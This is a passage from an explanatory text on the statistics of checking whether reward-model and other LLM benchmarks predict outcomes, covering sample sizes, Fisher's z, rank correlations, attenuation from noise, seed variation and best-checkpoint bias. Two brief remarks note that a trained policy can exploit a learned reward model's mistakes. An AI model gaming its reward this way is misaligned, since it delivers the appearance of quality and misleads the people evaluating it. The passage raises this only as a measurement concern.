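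| The benchmark's favourite is a good choice | Top-1 regret, in the units of the outcome | Best outcome minus mean outcome | It rests on one choice per set of models |
| The models placed high bring most of the available benefit | NDCG, with gains from measured outcomes | Must be computed; 0.699 for six models graded by rank as above | The best model can dominate the score |
| Two lists with different members agree near the top | RBO, with p and the depth stated | Must be computed; 0.353 for six shared models, p = 0.8 and a sum stopped at six | The choice of p sets the size of a lead |

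## How many models are needed?

About ten models are enough to detect a true correlation of 0.8, but estimating it to within roughly 0.15 takes 28. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 takes 30 models, and estimating it equally precisely takes 99. These figures come from a method that goes back to the statistician R. A. Fisher. The method assumes that the models are unrelated and the scores have no noise. This is rarely true in practice, so most studies need more models.

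### Fisher's z transformation

Suppose many teams repeat the same study, each with its own sample of n models. Their correlations will scatter around the true one. If the true correlation is 0, the scatter is symmetrical. If it is 0.9, the scatter is lopsided, because no correlation can exceed 1 but some studies will come out much lower than 0.9. Fisher's transformation corrects for this by stretching the scale near −1 and 1:

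z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)].

Correlations of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 become 0.55, 1.10 and 1.47. Over repeated studies, z follows an approximately normal distribution (a bell curve) around the transformed true correlation, which is written ζ. Its standard error, the typical distance between one study's z and ζ, is

1/√(n − 3).

The true correlation does not appear in this formula, so the number of models alone determines how far z scatters.

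If the benchmark and the outcome are unrelated, ζ is 0 and 95 percent of studies get a z within 1.96 standard errors of 0. A z outside that range is significant at the two-sided 5 percent level. If they are related, 80 percent of studies get a z above the point that lies 0.84 standard errors below ζ. A study therefore has 80 percent power when ζ is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors away from 0. Setting ζ equal to 2.80/√(n − 3) and solving for n gives

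n = 3 + (2.80/ζ)².

For a true correlation of 0.8, 2.80/1.10 is 2.55, its square is 6.5, and n is 9.5, which rounds up to ten models.

A shortcut is to use 8/r² models, where r is the expected correlation. This gives at least 80 percent power, according to MRC CBU's *Table of sample sizes required for tests*, a statistics page from a brain-research unit in Cambridge. The result is 32 models for a correlation of 0.5 and 13 for 0.8, slightly more than with Fisher's method.

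### The same calculation for ranks

Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, apply Fisher's transformation to rank correlations as well and change only the standard error:

- Pearson's r: 1/√(n − 3)
- Spearman's rho: √[(1 + rho²/2)/(n − 3)]
- Kendall's tau-a: √[0.437/(n − 4)]

Kendall's tau has the smallest standard error, but using it does not reduce the number of models needed, because tau is also smaller than r for the same data. If the two sets of scores are jointly normal, tau = (2/π) arcsin(r), so a Pearson correlation of 0.8 corresponds to a tau of 0.59. Each row of the next table shows one underlying relationship on all three scales, with the number of models needed for 80 percent power in a two-sided test at the 5 percent level.

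| True Pearson's r | Models for r | Equivalent rho | Models for rho | Equivalent tau | Models for tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 | 0.29 | 94 | 0.19 | 93 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 0.48 | 33 | 0.33 | 33 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 0.68 | 16 | 0.49 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.79 | 11 | 0.59 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.89 | 8 | 0.71 | 9 |

Using ranks costs one to three extra models when r is 0.5 or more.

### What a study of a given size can show

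Many benchmarks come with results for only a few models. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) counted the models in 585 evaluations of programming benchmarks and found that six was the most common number, used in 59 of them. The first row of this table would apply to a developer who correlated such a benchmark with an outcome using only those models.

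| Models | Smallest significant r | True r detected with 80% power | 95% interval if the study finds r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.92 | −0.03 to 0.98 |
| 9 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.29 to 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 17 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.52 to 0.92 |
| 28 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.61 to 0.90 |
| 56 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.68 to 0.88 |
| 113 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. If the true correlation is 0.5, a study of nine models has a 27 percent chance of a significant result. Since only correlations of 0.67 or more are significant with nine models, every significant positive result would overstate the true correlation by at least a third. Readers who see only the significant studies would overestimate how well benchmarks predict outcomes.

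The last column shows why detecting a correlation takes fewer models than estimating it precisely. Ten models are enough to detect a true correlation of 0.8, but a study of ten that finds 0.8 cannot exclude a true value of 0.4. Few people doubt that a sensible benchmark is related to the outcome, so ruling out a correlation of 0 adds little. It might be more useful to test whether the correlation exceeds 0.5. If the true value is 0.8, that test needs 30 models for 80 percent power, the same number needed to distinguish 0.5 from 0, because the two gaps are equally wide after Fisher's transformation.

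To plan for a given precision, Bonett and Wright start from a guess at the correlation and a desired interval width w. For Pearson's r at the 95 percent level, their first approximation is

n₀ = 4(1 − r²)²(1.96/w)² + 3.

With r = 0.8 and w = 0.3, n₀ is 25.1, which rounds up to 26. The Fisher interval for 26 models is 0.309 wide, slightly over the target, so a second step multiplies n₀ − 3 by (0.309/0.3)² and adds the 3 back, which gives 28 models. The interval then runs from 0.61 to 0.90. "Plus or minus 0.15" is only approximate because the interval extends further below 0.8 than above it.

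The table in Bonett and Wright gives 35 models for a Spearman correlation of 0.8 at the same confidence interval width. For a correlation of 0.5, a width of 0.3 requires 99 models for Pearson and 111 for Spearman. For a correlation of 0.8, narrowing the width to 0.2 requires 56 models for Pearson and 72 for Spearman. They give only 15 models for a Kendall's tau of 0.8 at a width of 0.3, but that tau corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.95. A tau of 0.6, which is close to a Pearson correlation of 0.8, requires 35 models.

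### Where the approximations fail

These formulas are least reliable for small samples, and most meta-evaluations have small samples. Bonett and Wright repeat an old recommendation to use Fisher's interval for Pearson's r only with 25 or more data points. The interval also assumes that the scores are jointly normal. Later work found that this assumption is safe to ignore only when the two variables are independent, although early simulations had suggested that it hardly mattered. If the variables are correlated, the interval can be seriously wrong when either one has heavy tails, meaning more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. One reward model in *Personalized RewardBench* had an accuracy eleven points below any other's, which is the sort of extreme value that can cause this error.

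The rank formulas still work if the scores become jointly normal after some order-preserving transformation, so it is less of a problem if many models score near the maximum on a benchmark. However, the formula for Kendall's tau is accurate only for values below 0.8 and works reasonably well only with more than ten data points.

Bonett and Wright tested their confidence interval formula for Spearman's rho on 20,000 simulated samples per condition. With 20 data points and a true correlation of 0.9, its 95 percent intervals contained the true value 95.1 percent of the time, compared with 92.4 percent for an older formula. With a true correlation of 0.95, the rates were 94.0 and 89.5 percent. These results are reassuring for a study of 20 models, but the simulations included no smaller samples, so they do not show how the intervals behave with six or nine models.

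### Exact limits for very small studies

With very few models, counting every possible order gives an exact p-value, as it did for the six models in *Personalized RewardBench*. Four models have 24 possible orders. One matches the outcome ranking perfectly and one reverses it, so even a perfect match has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083. A study that ranks four models therefore cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level in a two-sided test.

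| Models | Smallest significant rho | Smallest significant tau |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | none |
| 5 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 6 | 0.886 | 0.867 |
| 7 | 0.786 | 0.714 |
| 8 | 0.738 | 0.643 |
| 9 | 0.700 | 0.556 |

With five models, a perfect order has a two-sided p-value of 2/120, or 0.017, but swapping one neighbouring pair raises it to 0.083. With six, 12 of the 720 possible orders have a rho of at least 0.886: the perfect order, five with one neighbouring pair swapped, and six with two separate neighbouring pairs swapped. The p-value is 24/720, or 0.033, at a rho of 0.886 and 0.058 at the next possible value, 0.829. *Personalized RewardBench* could therefore have shown a significant rho only if its benchmark had ordered the models almost perfectly.

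A one-sided test counts only positive correlations, so it would halve these p-values and make a perfect ranking of four models significant (p = 0.042). Such a test is hard to justify here because the correlation can be negative, as Frick and colleagues found between scores on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark for reward models, and the quality of the trained policies.

Some authors acknowledge the limits of a small sample. Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, ranked five models on a set of dialogue games and compared the order with four other rankings. Kendall's tau was 0.60 with human preferences on LMArena, 0.40 and 0.20 with two tests of expert knowledge, and 0.00 with a web-browsing test. They call these values "descriptive rather than significant", and a tau of 0.60 with five models has a p-value of 0.23. They also suggest that tau would fall in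 this way if the games measure something new. That is possible, but the decline is weak evidence too, because with five models each step of 0.2 reflects a change in the order of a single pair.

### Nine reward models and a correlation of 0.77

Frick and colleagues' October 2024 study was an early attempt to link scores on a reward-model benchmark to the quality of trained policies. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, contains 16,038 human preferences between pairs of responses. It also has 2,555 prompts from five existing tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following, each with 32 responses and a program to check which are correct. The benchmark computes 12 metrics across 12 domains.

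The outcomes are the Arena Scores of the nine DPO-trained policies described earlier. These scores come from 12,190 votes that visitors to Chatbot Arena cast over six days in September 2024, in contests among the nine policies and three unmodified Llama models. Each model took part in about 2,032 contests. The main result is a Pearson correlation of 0.77 between the benchmark and the policies' Arena Scores.

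The interval around that figure takes four lines to work out:

- z = ½ ln(1.77/0.23) = 1.020
- standard error = 1/√(9 − 3) = 0.408
- interval for z = 1.020 ± 1.96 × 0.408 = 0.220 to 1.820
- interval for r = 0.22 to 0.95, after reversing the transformation with r = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1)

The study is therefore fairly good evidence of a positive relationship, but it does not show whether the benchmark is a weak predictor of outcomes or an excellent one. Even if the true correlation were 0.77, a repeat with nine new reward models would have only about a 70 percent chance of producing a significant result.

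The evidence is a little weaker for the simplest metric, accuracy on all the human preferences. Its correlation of 0.71 has a p-value of about 0.03, and Spearman's rho for the same nine rows is 0.67, just below the 0.700 in the table above. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.80 for a version of accuracy that gives more weight to each reward model's weakest categories. With nine models, there is no reason to treat 0.71, 0.77 and 0.80 as different. A study that computes dozens of correlations will also find some high ones by luck, and the interval does not account for this.

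Frick and colleagues limited their experiment to nine models "for cost reasons" and list this among the study's limitations. They scored five more reward models on the benchmark without training policies from them. If they had trained policies from those five and still found a correlation of 0.77, the interval would have been 0.40 to 0.92. Reducing its width to 0.3 would take 34 reward models, which means 25 more training runs and about three times as many votes in total to keep the same number per policy. Malik and colleagues' correlation of 0.87 over 113 reward models has an interval of 0.82 to 0.91, but it comes from best-of-N sampling, which doesn't require training any policies.

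### Ten models or 250?

Two published recommendations about sample size look impossible to reconcile, since one is at least ten and the other is close to 250.

In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) studied how well benchmarks agree with one another, using more than 50 benchmarks and more than 200 models. They repeatedly drew random subsets of models and recalculated Kendall's tau for each one, rather than deriving a sample size from a formula. With small subsets, the standard deviation of tau was close to 0.25. The agreement between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, a test of conversation, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the models. They advise using at least ten models, preferably more, chosen at random from the full range of sizes, architectures and training methods. In their tests, choosing models this way reduced the standard deviation from 0.31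 to 0.20. Also changing the reference benchmark and how they judged agreement reduced it to 0.10. They built these practices into BenchBench, a software package and leaderboard for comparing benchmarks.

Bonett and Wright's formula gives a similar answer. For a true tau of 0.7, it puts the standard deviation of the estimate at 0.24 with six models and 0.14 with ten. A study of ten models that found a tau of 0.7 would have an interval of about 0.33 to 0.88, so ten is the minimum for avoiding the most extreme results but is too few for a precise estimate. Resampling can also make estimates from larger samples look more precise than they are. The subsets come from one limited pool, so large subsets agree partly because they share many of the same models. Results from entirely new models would vary more.

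The second recommendation comes from psychology. Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013), in *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, begin with a questionnaire study in which the correlation between two scales was 0.69 after 20 participants and 0.26 after 274. To find out when a correlation stops drifting, they simulated 100,000 studies for each of seven true correlations. They added participants one at a time, from 20 to 1,000, and recalculated the correlation after each. They called a correlation stable once it stayed within a chosen distance of the true value at all larger sample sizes. This table shows the sample size by which 80 percent of the simulated studies were stable.

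| True correlation | Stable within 0.10 | Stable within 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 238 | 57 |
| 0.3 | 212 | 51 |
| 0.5 | 143 | 34 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 20 |

The advice to use a sample size approaching 250 comes from the first row, because the average published correlation in personality and social psychology is about 0.21. Most of the difference between 250 and ten comes from assuming a true correlation of 0.2 and accepting errors of no more than 0.10. Raising the true correlation to 0.7, which is more typical of benchmarks, lowers the requirement from 238 to 65. Accepting errors of up to 0.20 lowers it further to 20, the smallest sample size in the simulations. The highest true correlation they included was 0.7. At 0.8, Fisher's method implies that 80 percent of studies with ten models would find a correlation between 0.55 and 0.92.

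Schönbrodt and Perugini's criterion is also stricter than an ordinary confidence interval, because the sample correlation must stay close to the true value both at a given sample size and at every larger one. For a true correlation of 0.7, a 95 percent confidence interval with a width of 0.2 requires 105 data points, while their criterion requires 129 for 95 percent confidence that the sample correlation will stay within 0.10 of the true value.

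The 2013 paper defined the acceptable distance on Fisher's z scale, but because of a misplaced parenthesis in the code, its simulations used ordinary correlation units. Schönbrodt later published corrected code in *corEvol*, under the username nicebread. On the z scale, a distance of 0.10 takes about 260 data points whatever the true correlation is, because the standard error of z depends only on the sample size. Strong correlations no longer need fewer data points, because the same distance in z allows a smaller error in r when the correlation is strong. Around 0.8, it allows only values between 0.76 and 0.83. According to the correction, ordinary correlation units are the better choice anyway, and the published table is correct for those units.

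A study that has to train a policy for every data point will rarely get near 65 models, let alone 250, so it helps to state in advance what a smaller number can show. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) do this in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, which compares nine ways to measure how persuasive language models are. They cite advice to use at least ten models and chose fifteen. They calculate that a rank correlation over fifteen models has a standard error of about 0.27 when the true value is near 0, and they judge this sufficient to tell strong agreement from little or none. The average correlation between the methods they considered reliable was 0.25. For a single pair of methods, a correlation of 0.25 over fifteen models has an interval from about −0.31 to 0.68, which rules out close agreement but not moderate agreement.

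## How many seeds, prompts and judgments does each model need?

One training run per model is usually enough to test whether a benchmark predicts outcomes, if the rest of the budget can be spent on more models. But noise in the scores makes the observed correlation smaller than the true one on average, so the sample sizes in the previous section, which assume noise-free scores, are too small for most studies.

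### How noise shrinks a correlation

The psychologist Charles Spearman, after whom the rank correlation is named, worked out the size of this effect in 1904. Statisticians call it attenuation. Write a model's measured benchmark score as X = B + e, where B is the score it would get on an unlimited number of prompts. Write its measured outcome as Y = Q + f, where Q is its average outcome over unlimited training runs, prompts and judgments. Suppose that the errors e and f have nothing to do with each other or with B and Q. The errors then leave the covariance unchanged but increase both variances:

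- cov(X, Y) = cov(B, Q)
- var(X) = var(B) + var(e)
- var(Y) = var(Q) + var(f)

Reliability is the share of the measured variance that reflects real differences between models, so the benchmark's reliability is R_X = var(B)/var(X) and the outcome's is R_Y = var(Q)/var(Y). A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, which gives

r_observed = cov(B, Q)/√[var(X) · var(Y)] = r_true · √(R_X · R_Y).

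If the true correlation is 0.8, the benchmark is measured without error and the outcome has a reliability of 0.5, the expected observed correlation is 0.8 × √0.5 = 0.57. A study needs 23 models to detect a correlation of 0.57 with 80 percent power, compared with ten for a correlation of 0.8.

Averaging k independent runs divides the error variance by k. If one run has reliability R₁, the average has reliability

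R_k = kR₁/[1 + (k − 1)R₁].

If one run has a reliability of 0.5, two runs give 0.67, three give 0.75, four give 0.80 and ten give 0.91, so the first extra run helps most. The same formula works for prompts and votes, where k is the new number of prompts or votes divided by the original number.

### Votes and prompts in the nine-model study

The published intervals for the nine Arena Scores show how much noise the votes added. The scores have a standard deviation of 17.4 points, so their variance is about 304. Each 95 percent interval extends a little over nine points on either side of the score, which implies a standard error of about 5 and an error variance of about 25. The reliability with respect to votes is therefore (304 − 25)/304, or 0.92.

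The benchmark is even more reliable, at 0.98. Its nine accuracies have a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points, and each has a standard error of about 0.4 points because it is measured on 16,038 pairs. About 2,400 pairs would have given a reliability of 0.90.

Together, these two sources of noise would reduce a true correlation of 0.81 to the observed 0.77. Doubling the votes would raise the outcome's reliability to 0.96 and the expected correlation to 0.79. Doubling the number of reward models instead would narrow the interval around 0.77 from 0.22–0.95 to 0.47–0.91.

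The figure of 0.92 doesn't account for training noise, because Frick and colleagues trained only one policy per reward model. If one training run went unusually well, its policy would win more votes, and the calculation would treat that luck as a real difference between reward models. They removed one source of luck by giving all nine reward models the same responses and the same randomly drawn ranks for the rejected responses. No reward model could benefit from an easier draw, but all nine results depend on that one draw.

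A reliability of 0.92 also leaves some of the order uncertain. Two Arena Scores must differ by about 14 points before the difference is significant, and only 23 of the 36 pairs of policies differ by that much. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, propose a version of pairwise accuracy that allows for this. For each pair of systems, they calculate a one-sided p-value from the human judgments and another from the automatic metric. The p-value is near 0 if the first system is clearly better, 0.5 if the two are level and near 1 if the first is clearly worse. Their measure, soft pairwise accuracy, is the average over all pairs of

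1 − |p_human − p_metric|.

For example, the policy trained with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 1176 and the one trained with InternLM2-20B-Reward scored 1173, a difference with a p-value of about 0.34. The Skywork model also ranks higher on the benchmark, with a p-value of about 0.005. For this pair, the benchmark scores 1 on ordinary pairwise accuracy and 0.67 on soft pairwise accuracy. If the votes had favoured the InternLM2 policy by three points, those scores would have been 0 and 0.34.

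On translation data with 12 to 15 systems per language pair, this change raised the number of significant differences between metrics by 31 percent on average. It also gave narrower intervals when there were few human judgments per system. But the p-values only reflect variation between test sentences. That is reasonable for comparing finished translation systems, but in a study of reward models it would ignore variation between training runs.

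### Where the noise in an outcome comes from

The error in a policy's outcome has at least four parts. Suppose a study trains s policies with each reward model, averages c checkpoints (saved copies of the policy from different points in training) per run, collects m responses per run and uses j judges. If the parts are independent, the error variance is roughly

σ²_seed/s + σ²_checkpoint/(sc) + σ²_response/(sm) + σ²_judge/j.

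According to the formula, repeating the evaluation reduces only the sampling noise, while training with more seeds reduces both the sampling noise and the seed noise. Suppose the seed and the sampled responses each contribute a variance of 1. Evaluating one policy ten times and averaging the scores leaves a total variance of 1.1, while evaluating two separately trained policies once each leaves 1.0. Evaluation usually takes much less compute than training, so it makes sense to repeat it, but only until its noise is small compared with the seed noise.

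A single evaluation on a small test can be very noisy. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine finished models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample responses. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points, the largest on two mathematics competitions of 30 and 40 questions. One question on the 30-question test is worth 3.3 points. They recommend averaging at least ten evaluations on tests of this size. Changing the hardware moved one model's score by up to 8 points, so a study should also evaluate all its policies on the same machines.

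Repeated sampling does not help if there are too few questions. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about reinforcement learning on a small budget, Verma (2026) describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when he expanded it from 36 samples to 500.

Only more judges, with different biases, reduce the judge term. It can be large, as the disagreement among Han and Kim's five judges showed.

### How much do results vary between seeds?

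Before language models became the main application, researchers in deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error, were already asking how many runs a comparison needs. Colas and colleagues (2018) used power analysis to estimate how many seeds are needed to compare two algorithms. Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, warned against drawing conclusions from a handful of runs.

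Several papers use three seeds when they train language models with reinforcement learning. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) and *QLPO* (2026) test new training algorithms for reasoning, and *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trains models to write code. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) and *PRIOR* (2026) train models that work with images. *MLToolBench* (2026) trains agents to carry out machine-learning projects, and *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) trains a model on mathematics.

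| Study | Model size (parameters) | Outcome | Standard deviation across three seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* | 9 billion | Average of 14 benchmarks | 0.3 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 1.5 and 7 billion | Average of six mathematics benchmarks | 0.4–0.6 |
| *QLPO* | 3 and 7 billion | Average of five benchmarks | 0.4–0.7 |
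| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32 billion | One coding benchmark | 0.5 or less |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7 billion | One coding benchmark | 0.7–1.0 |
| *MLToolBench* | 35 billion | Success rate on project tasks | 0.6–1.0 |
| *PRIOR* | 7 billion | Pooled accuracy on five benchmarks | 0.2 and 1.1 |
| *When Correct Solutions Repeat* | 7 billion | Competition mathematics, one attempt | 0.6 |
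| *When Correct Solutions Repeat* | 7 billion | Competition mathematics, best of 256 attempts | 2.3 |

The standard deviation across seeds is typically half a point to one point, but three seeds give a very imprecise estimate of it. If three runs have a standard deviation of 1, the 95 percent interval for the true value runs from about 0.5 to 6.3. *PRIOR* found standard deviations of 0.19 from one starting model and 1.08 from another, and even this nearly sixfold difference has a p-value of 0.06.

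All these studies used rewards that a program or a known answer can largely check. A policy trained on a learned reward model can also exploit that model's mistakes, perhaps in some runs and not others, so seeds could matter more there. The closest evidence comes from the two pairs of near-identical reward models in Malik and colleagues' PPO study. Their differences of 0.8 and 1.3 points imply a standard deviation of about 0.8. This estimate is rough because it rests on only two pairs, and it includes noise from training the reward models as well as the policies.

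Noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 points matters more when the policies' true scores are close together. Reliability is 0.86 if the true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, but only 0.5 if their standard deviation is 0.8 points. The nine strongest policies in the PPO study all scored within 1.2 points of one another, so the variance of their scores is at most 0.4. The estimated noise variance is about 0.6, so noise alone could account for all the differences among them.

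The results of fine-tuning and pretraining also vary between seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model repeatedly with the same data and settings. The variation between runs was about twice as large as the error bar usually quoted for a benchmark score, which accounts only for the choice of questions.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured the variation in pretraining more thoroughly. They trained ten one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting weights, and ten that differed only in the order of the training data. Training the 20 models took 23,000 GPU-hours, so they looked for a measure that needs less compute, and found one in how much scores fluctuate between the last checkpoints of a single run. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more between these checkpoints also varied more between starting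 weights (R² = 0.82) and between data orders (R² = 0.86). One run can therefore show which benchmarks are noisy. These correlations are across benchmarks, so they do not imply that checkpoint noise and seed noise are the same size. They also come from pretraining, and may not hold in reinforcement learning.

They also studied how noise affects rankings. They ranked 25 sets of training data using small models and checked how many pairs kept the same order with one-billion-parameter models. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and worst models by the noise between checkpoints. This signal-to-noise ratio correlated at 0.79 with the share of pairs in the right order, while the gap alone and the noise alone were poor predictors. The attenuation formula predicts this pattern, since reliability also depends on both real differences and noise.

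Two of their remedies need no extra training. Averaging the last few checkpoints of both the small and the large models raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 68.9 to 71.3 percent for an average of 30 benchmarks. Scoring the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, instead of marking its answer right or wrong, raised the signal-to-noise ratio on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 1.2 to 7.0. Adding questions was less dependable. A 1,000-question subset of ARC Easy, a science test, ordered the data sets better than MMLU, a general knowledge test with about ten times as many questions.

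### How to spend 24 training runs

Suppose a team can do 24 training runs, a single run has a reliability of 0.5, the true correlation is 0.8 and the benchmark has no measurement error. The team can train once with each of 24 reward models, or several times with each of a smaller number. The attenuation formula gives the expected correlation, and Fisher's method gives the power.

| Reward models | Seeds each | Reliability | Expected correlation | Power | 95% interval around the expected correlation |
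|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 84% | 0.21 to 0.79 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 65% | 0.13 to 0.89 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 48% | −0.02 to 0.94 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 34% | −0.23 to 0.97 |

For a fixed number of training runs, repeating seeds raises the expected correlation, but having fewer models widens the confidence interval by more. Doubling the seeds raises the correlation by less than a factor of √2, because some of the variance reflects real differences between models, while doubling the models shrinks the standard error by more than √2, because the error is proportional to 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. Even when training is noisy enough that one-seed reliability is only 0.2, power is 40 percent with 24 models and one seed each, compared with 32 percent with 12 models and two seeds each.

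The same reasoning applies to votes. If Frick and colleagues had trained 18 policies instead of 9 and collected half as many votes per policy, the total number of votes would have stayed about the same. The outcome's reliability would have fallen from 0.92 to 0.85 and the expected correlation from 0.77 to 0.74, but power would have risen from about 70 to 96 percent. The nine extra training runs would have cost money.

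The calculation assumes that suitable reward models already exist. If a team has to train each reward model before it can train a policy, an extra model takes more resources than an extra seed, so the advantage of adding models shrinks. The extra models must also be independent of the others, since a slightly altered copy of a model already in the study adds little information.

### When a study still needs repeated seeds

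With only one run per model, researchers cannot estimate how reliable their results are, so they cannot tell a weak benchmark from a noisy outcome. They can estimate reliability by repeating only some of the models. With 24 runs, for example, a team could train once with each of 16 reward models and twice with each of four others. If d is the difference between the two runs of a repeated model, the seed variance is the average of d²/2 over the four repeated models. This design gives a rough measure of the noise but lowers power from 84 percent to roughly 75 percent.

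Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, where single runs used up to 16,000 GPU-hours. They ran one training recipe three times and found that its estimated final pass rate varied by about 0.02 either way. They used this margin to judge whether differences between other recipes, each run once, were meaningful. This assumes that all the recipes are about equally noisy, which three runs of one recipe cannot establish.

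Repeated runs matter most when a team wants to choose between particular reward models. If runs have a standard deviation σ, detecting a true difference d between two reward models with 80 percent power takes about

2(2.80σ/d)²

runs with each. For a standard deviation of 0.5 points and a difference of 1 point, this is four runs each, or about six after allowing for the fact that the team must also estimate σ. With the standard deviation of 0.8 suggested by the PPO study, confirming a difference of 0.4 points would take about 60 runs each.

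Using the same seed numbers for both methods sometimes makes the measured difference between them vary less. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, the smaller models improved by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points over the three seeds. The standard deviation of these gains was 0.17, compared with about 0.76 expected from unrelated runs. In *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning*, however, the paired differences had a standard deviation of 0.61, slightly more than the 0.47 expected from unrelated runs.

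### The bias from reporting the best checkpoint

For each PPO outcome, Malik and colleagues report the score of the best intermediate checkpoint across several training settings. The highest of several noisy scores tends to overestimate how good that checkpoint is. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest score will be about 0.8 points too high on average. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the real bias is probably smaller.

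If every reward model gets the same number of attempts and the noise is similar, selecting the best attempt raises all the outcomes by about the same amount and hardly changes the correlation. It does bias comparisons with models that had fewer attempts. The best PPO policy scored 60.7, and a comparison model trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3. Selection alone could produce that lead, but it does not explain why reward models built on a different base model did badly. Malik and colleagues gave these reward models an extra round of training with another setting, which could only have helped them, and the gap remained.

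Reporting the best checkpoint also changes what the outcome measures. A policy may improve at first and then get worse as it learns to exploit the reward model. Reporting its best checkpoint would hide the decline, although a developer who trained for a fixed time would end up with the worse policy. *MLToolBench* avoids both problems by evaluating the final checkpoint of every run. Another solution is to choose the checkpoint using separate tests. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which has AI agents improve a small language model, reports both the final checkpoint and one chosen using proxy tests. For models trained by Claude Code, choosing the checkpoint this way raised the average mathematics score from 58.7 to 61.0 and cut the standard deviation across seeds from 5.6 to 1.7. The averages for science and medicine also rose, but their standard deviations more than doubled.

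### The danger of correcting too much

Dividing an observed correlation by √(R_X · R_Y) estimates the true correlation, but any error in the reliabilities R_X and R_Y carries over to the estimate. For the nine Arena Scores, correcting for votes and prompts raises the correlation from 0.77 to 0.81. Nobody knows how much the scores would vary between training runs. If the standard deviation were 5 points, the corrected correlation would be 0.85. If it were 10 points, the corrected correlation would be 1.01, which is impossible. A standard deviation of 10 points is conceivable, since a policy with a 10-point lead wins only about 51.4 percent of its contests. A study that assumed whichever value suited it could therefore report almost any correlation from 0.81 to 1.

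The correction multiplies both ends of the interval by the same factor. If seed noise is assumed to be 10 points, 0.22–0.95 becomes 0.29–1.25, before allowing for uncertainty in the reliabilities. The correction therefore doesn't strengthen the evidence, and a correlation that was not significant before it is still not significant afterward.

The formula also assumes that the benchmark's errors and the outcome's errors are unrelated. If both use the same prompts or the same judge, the same accident can raise a policy's score on both. This inflates the observed correlation, and the correction raises it further. Malik and colleagues reduced this risk by checking that their benchmark's prompts did not overlap with those of 20 common evaluations.

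Whether to correct the correlation for noise depends on how developers will use the benchmark. They will choose reward models by the benchmark's actual, noisy scores, so a study of its practical value should not correct for that noise. Correcting for noise in the outcome is reasonable if the aim is to predict how good a reward model's policies are on average. For a team that will train only one policy, the uncorrected correlation with single-run outcomes is a better guide, because the team's result will depend partly on chance variation in that run.

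## How many outcome tasks are needed?

A study needs only a few outcome tasks if its claims are limited to those tasks, and many more if they extend to untested ones. Malik and colleagues' PPO outcome, for example, was an average over nine named tasks. A developer who cares about only those nine can treat the average as the outcome, and the previous section covered errors in that average. For most developers, who have other uses in mind, the nine tasks are a sample, and another nine would have given a different correlation.

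Adding models does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from sampling only a few outcome tasks. Suppose a benchmark's true correlation with the outcome varies from task to task, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A study with four randomly chosen tasks and an unlimited number of models would measure those four correlations exactly, but its 95 percent interval for the mean over all tasks would still extend 0.32 on either side of the estimate. Reducing that margin to 0.10 would take about 18 tasks.

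### Splitting scores into parts

Generalisability theory, which comes from psychological and educational testing, measures how much the choice of tasks matters. It treats a model's score on a task as a sum:

score = overall mean + model effect + task effect + model-by-task interaction + residual.

The model effect is how much better than average the model is across all tasks, and the task effect is how easy the task is for all models. The interaction is the model's strength or weakness on that task, and the residual is noise that would change if someone repeated the evaluation. In this invented example, four policies each attempt four tasks.

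| Policy | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79 | 65 | 59 | 53 | 64 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 54 | 50 | 61 |
| C | 67 | 61 | 59 | 45 | 58 |
| D | 64 | 60 | 52 | 52 | 57 |
| Mean | 70 | 64 | 56 | 50 | 60 |

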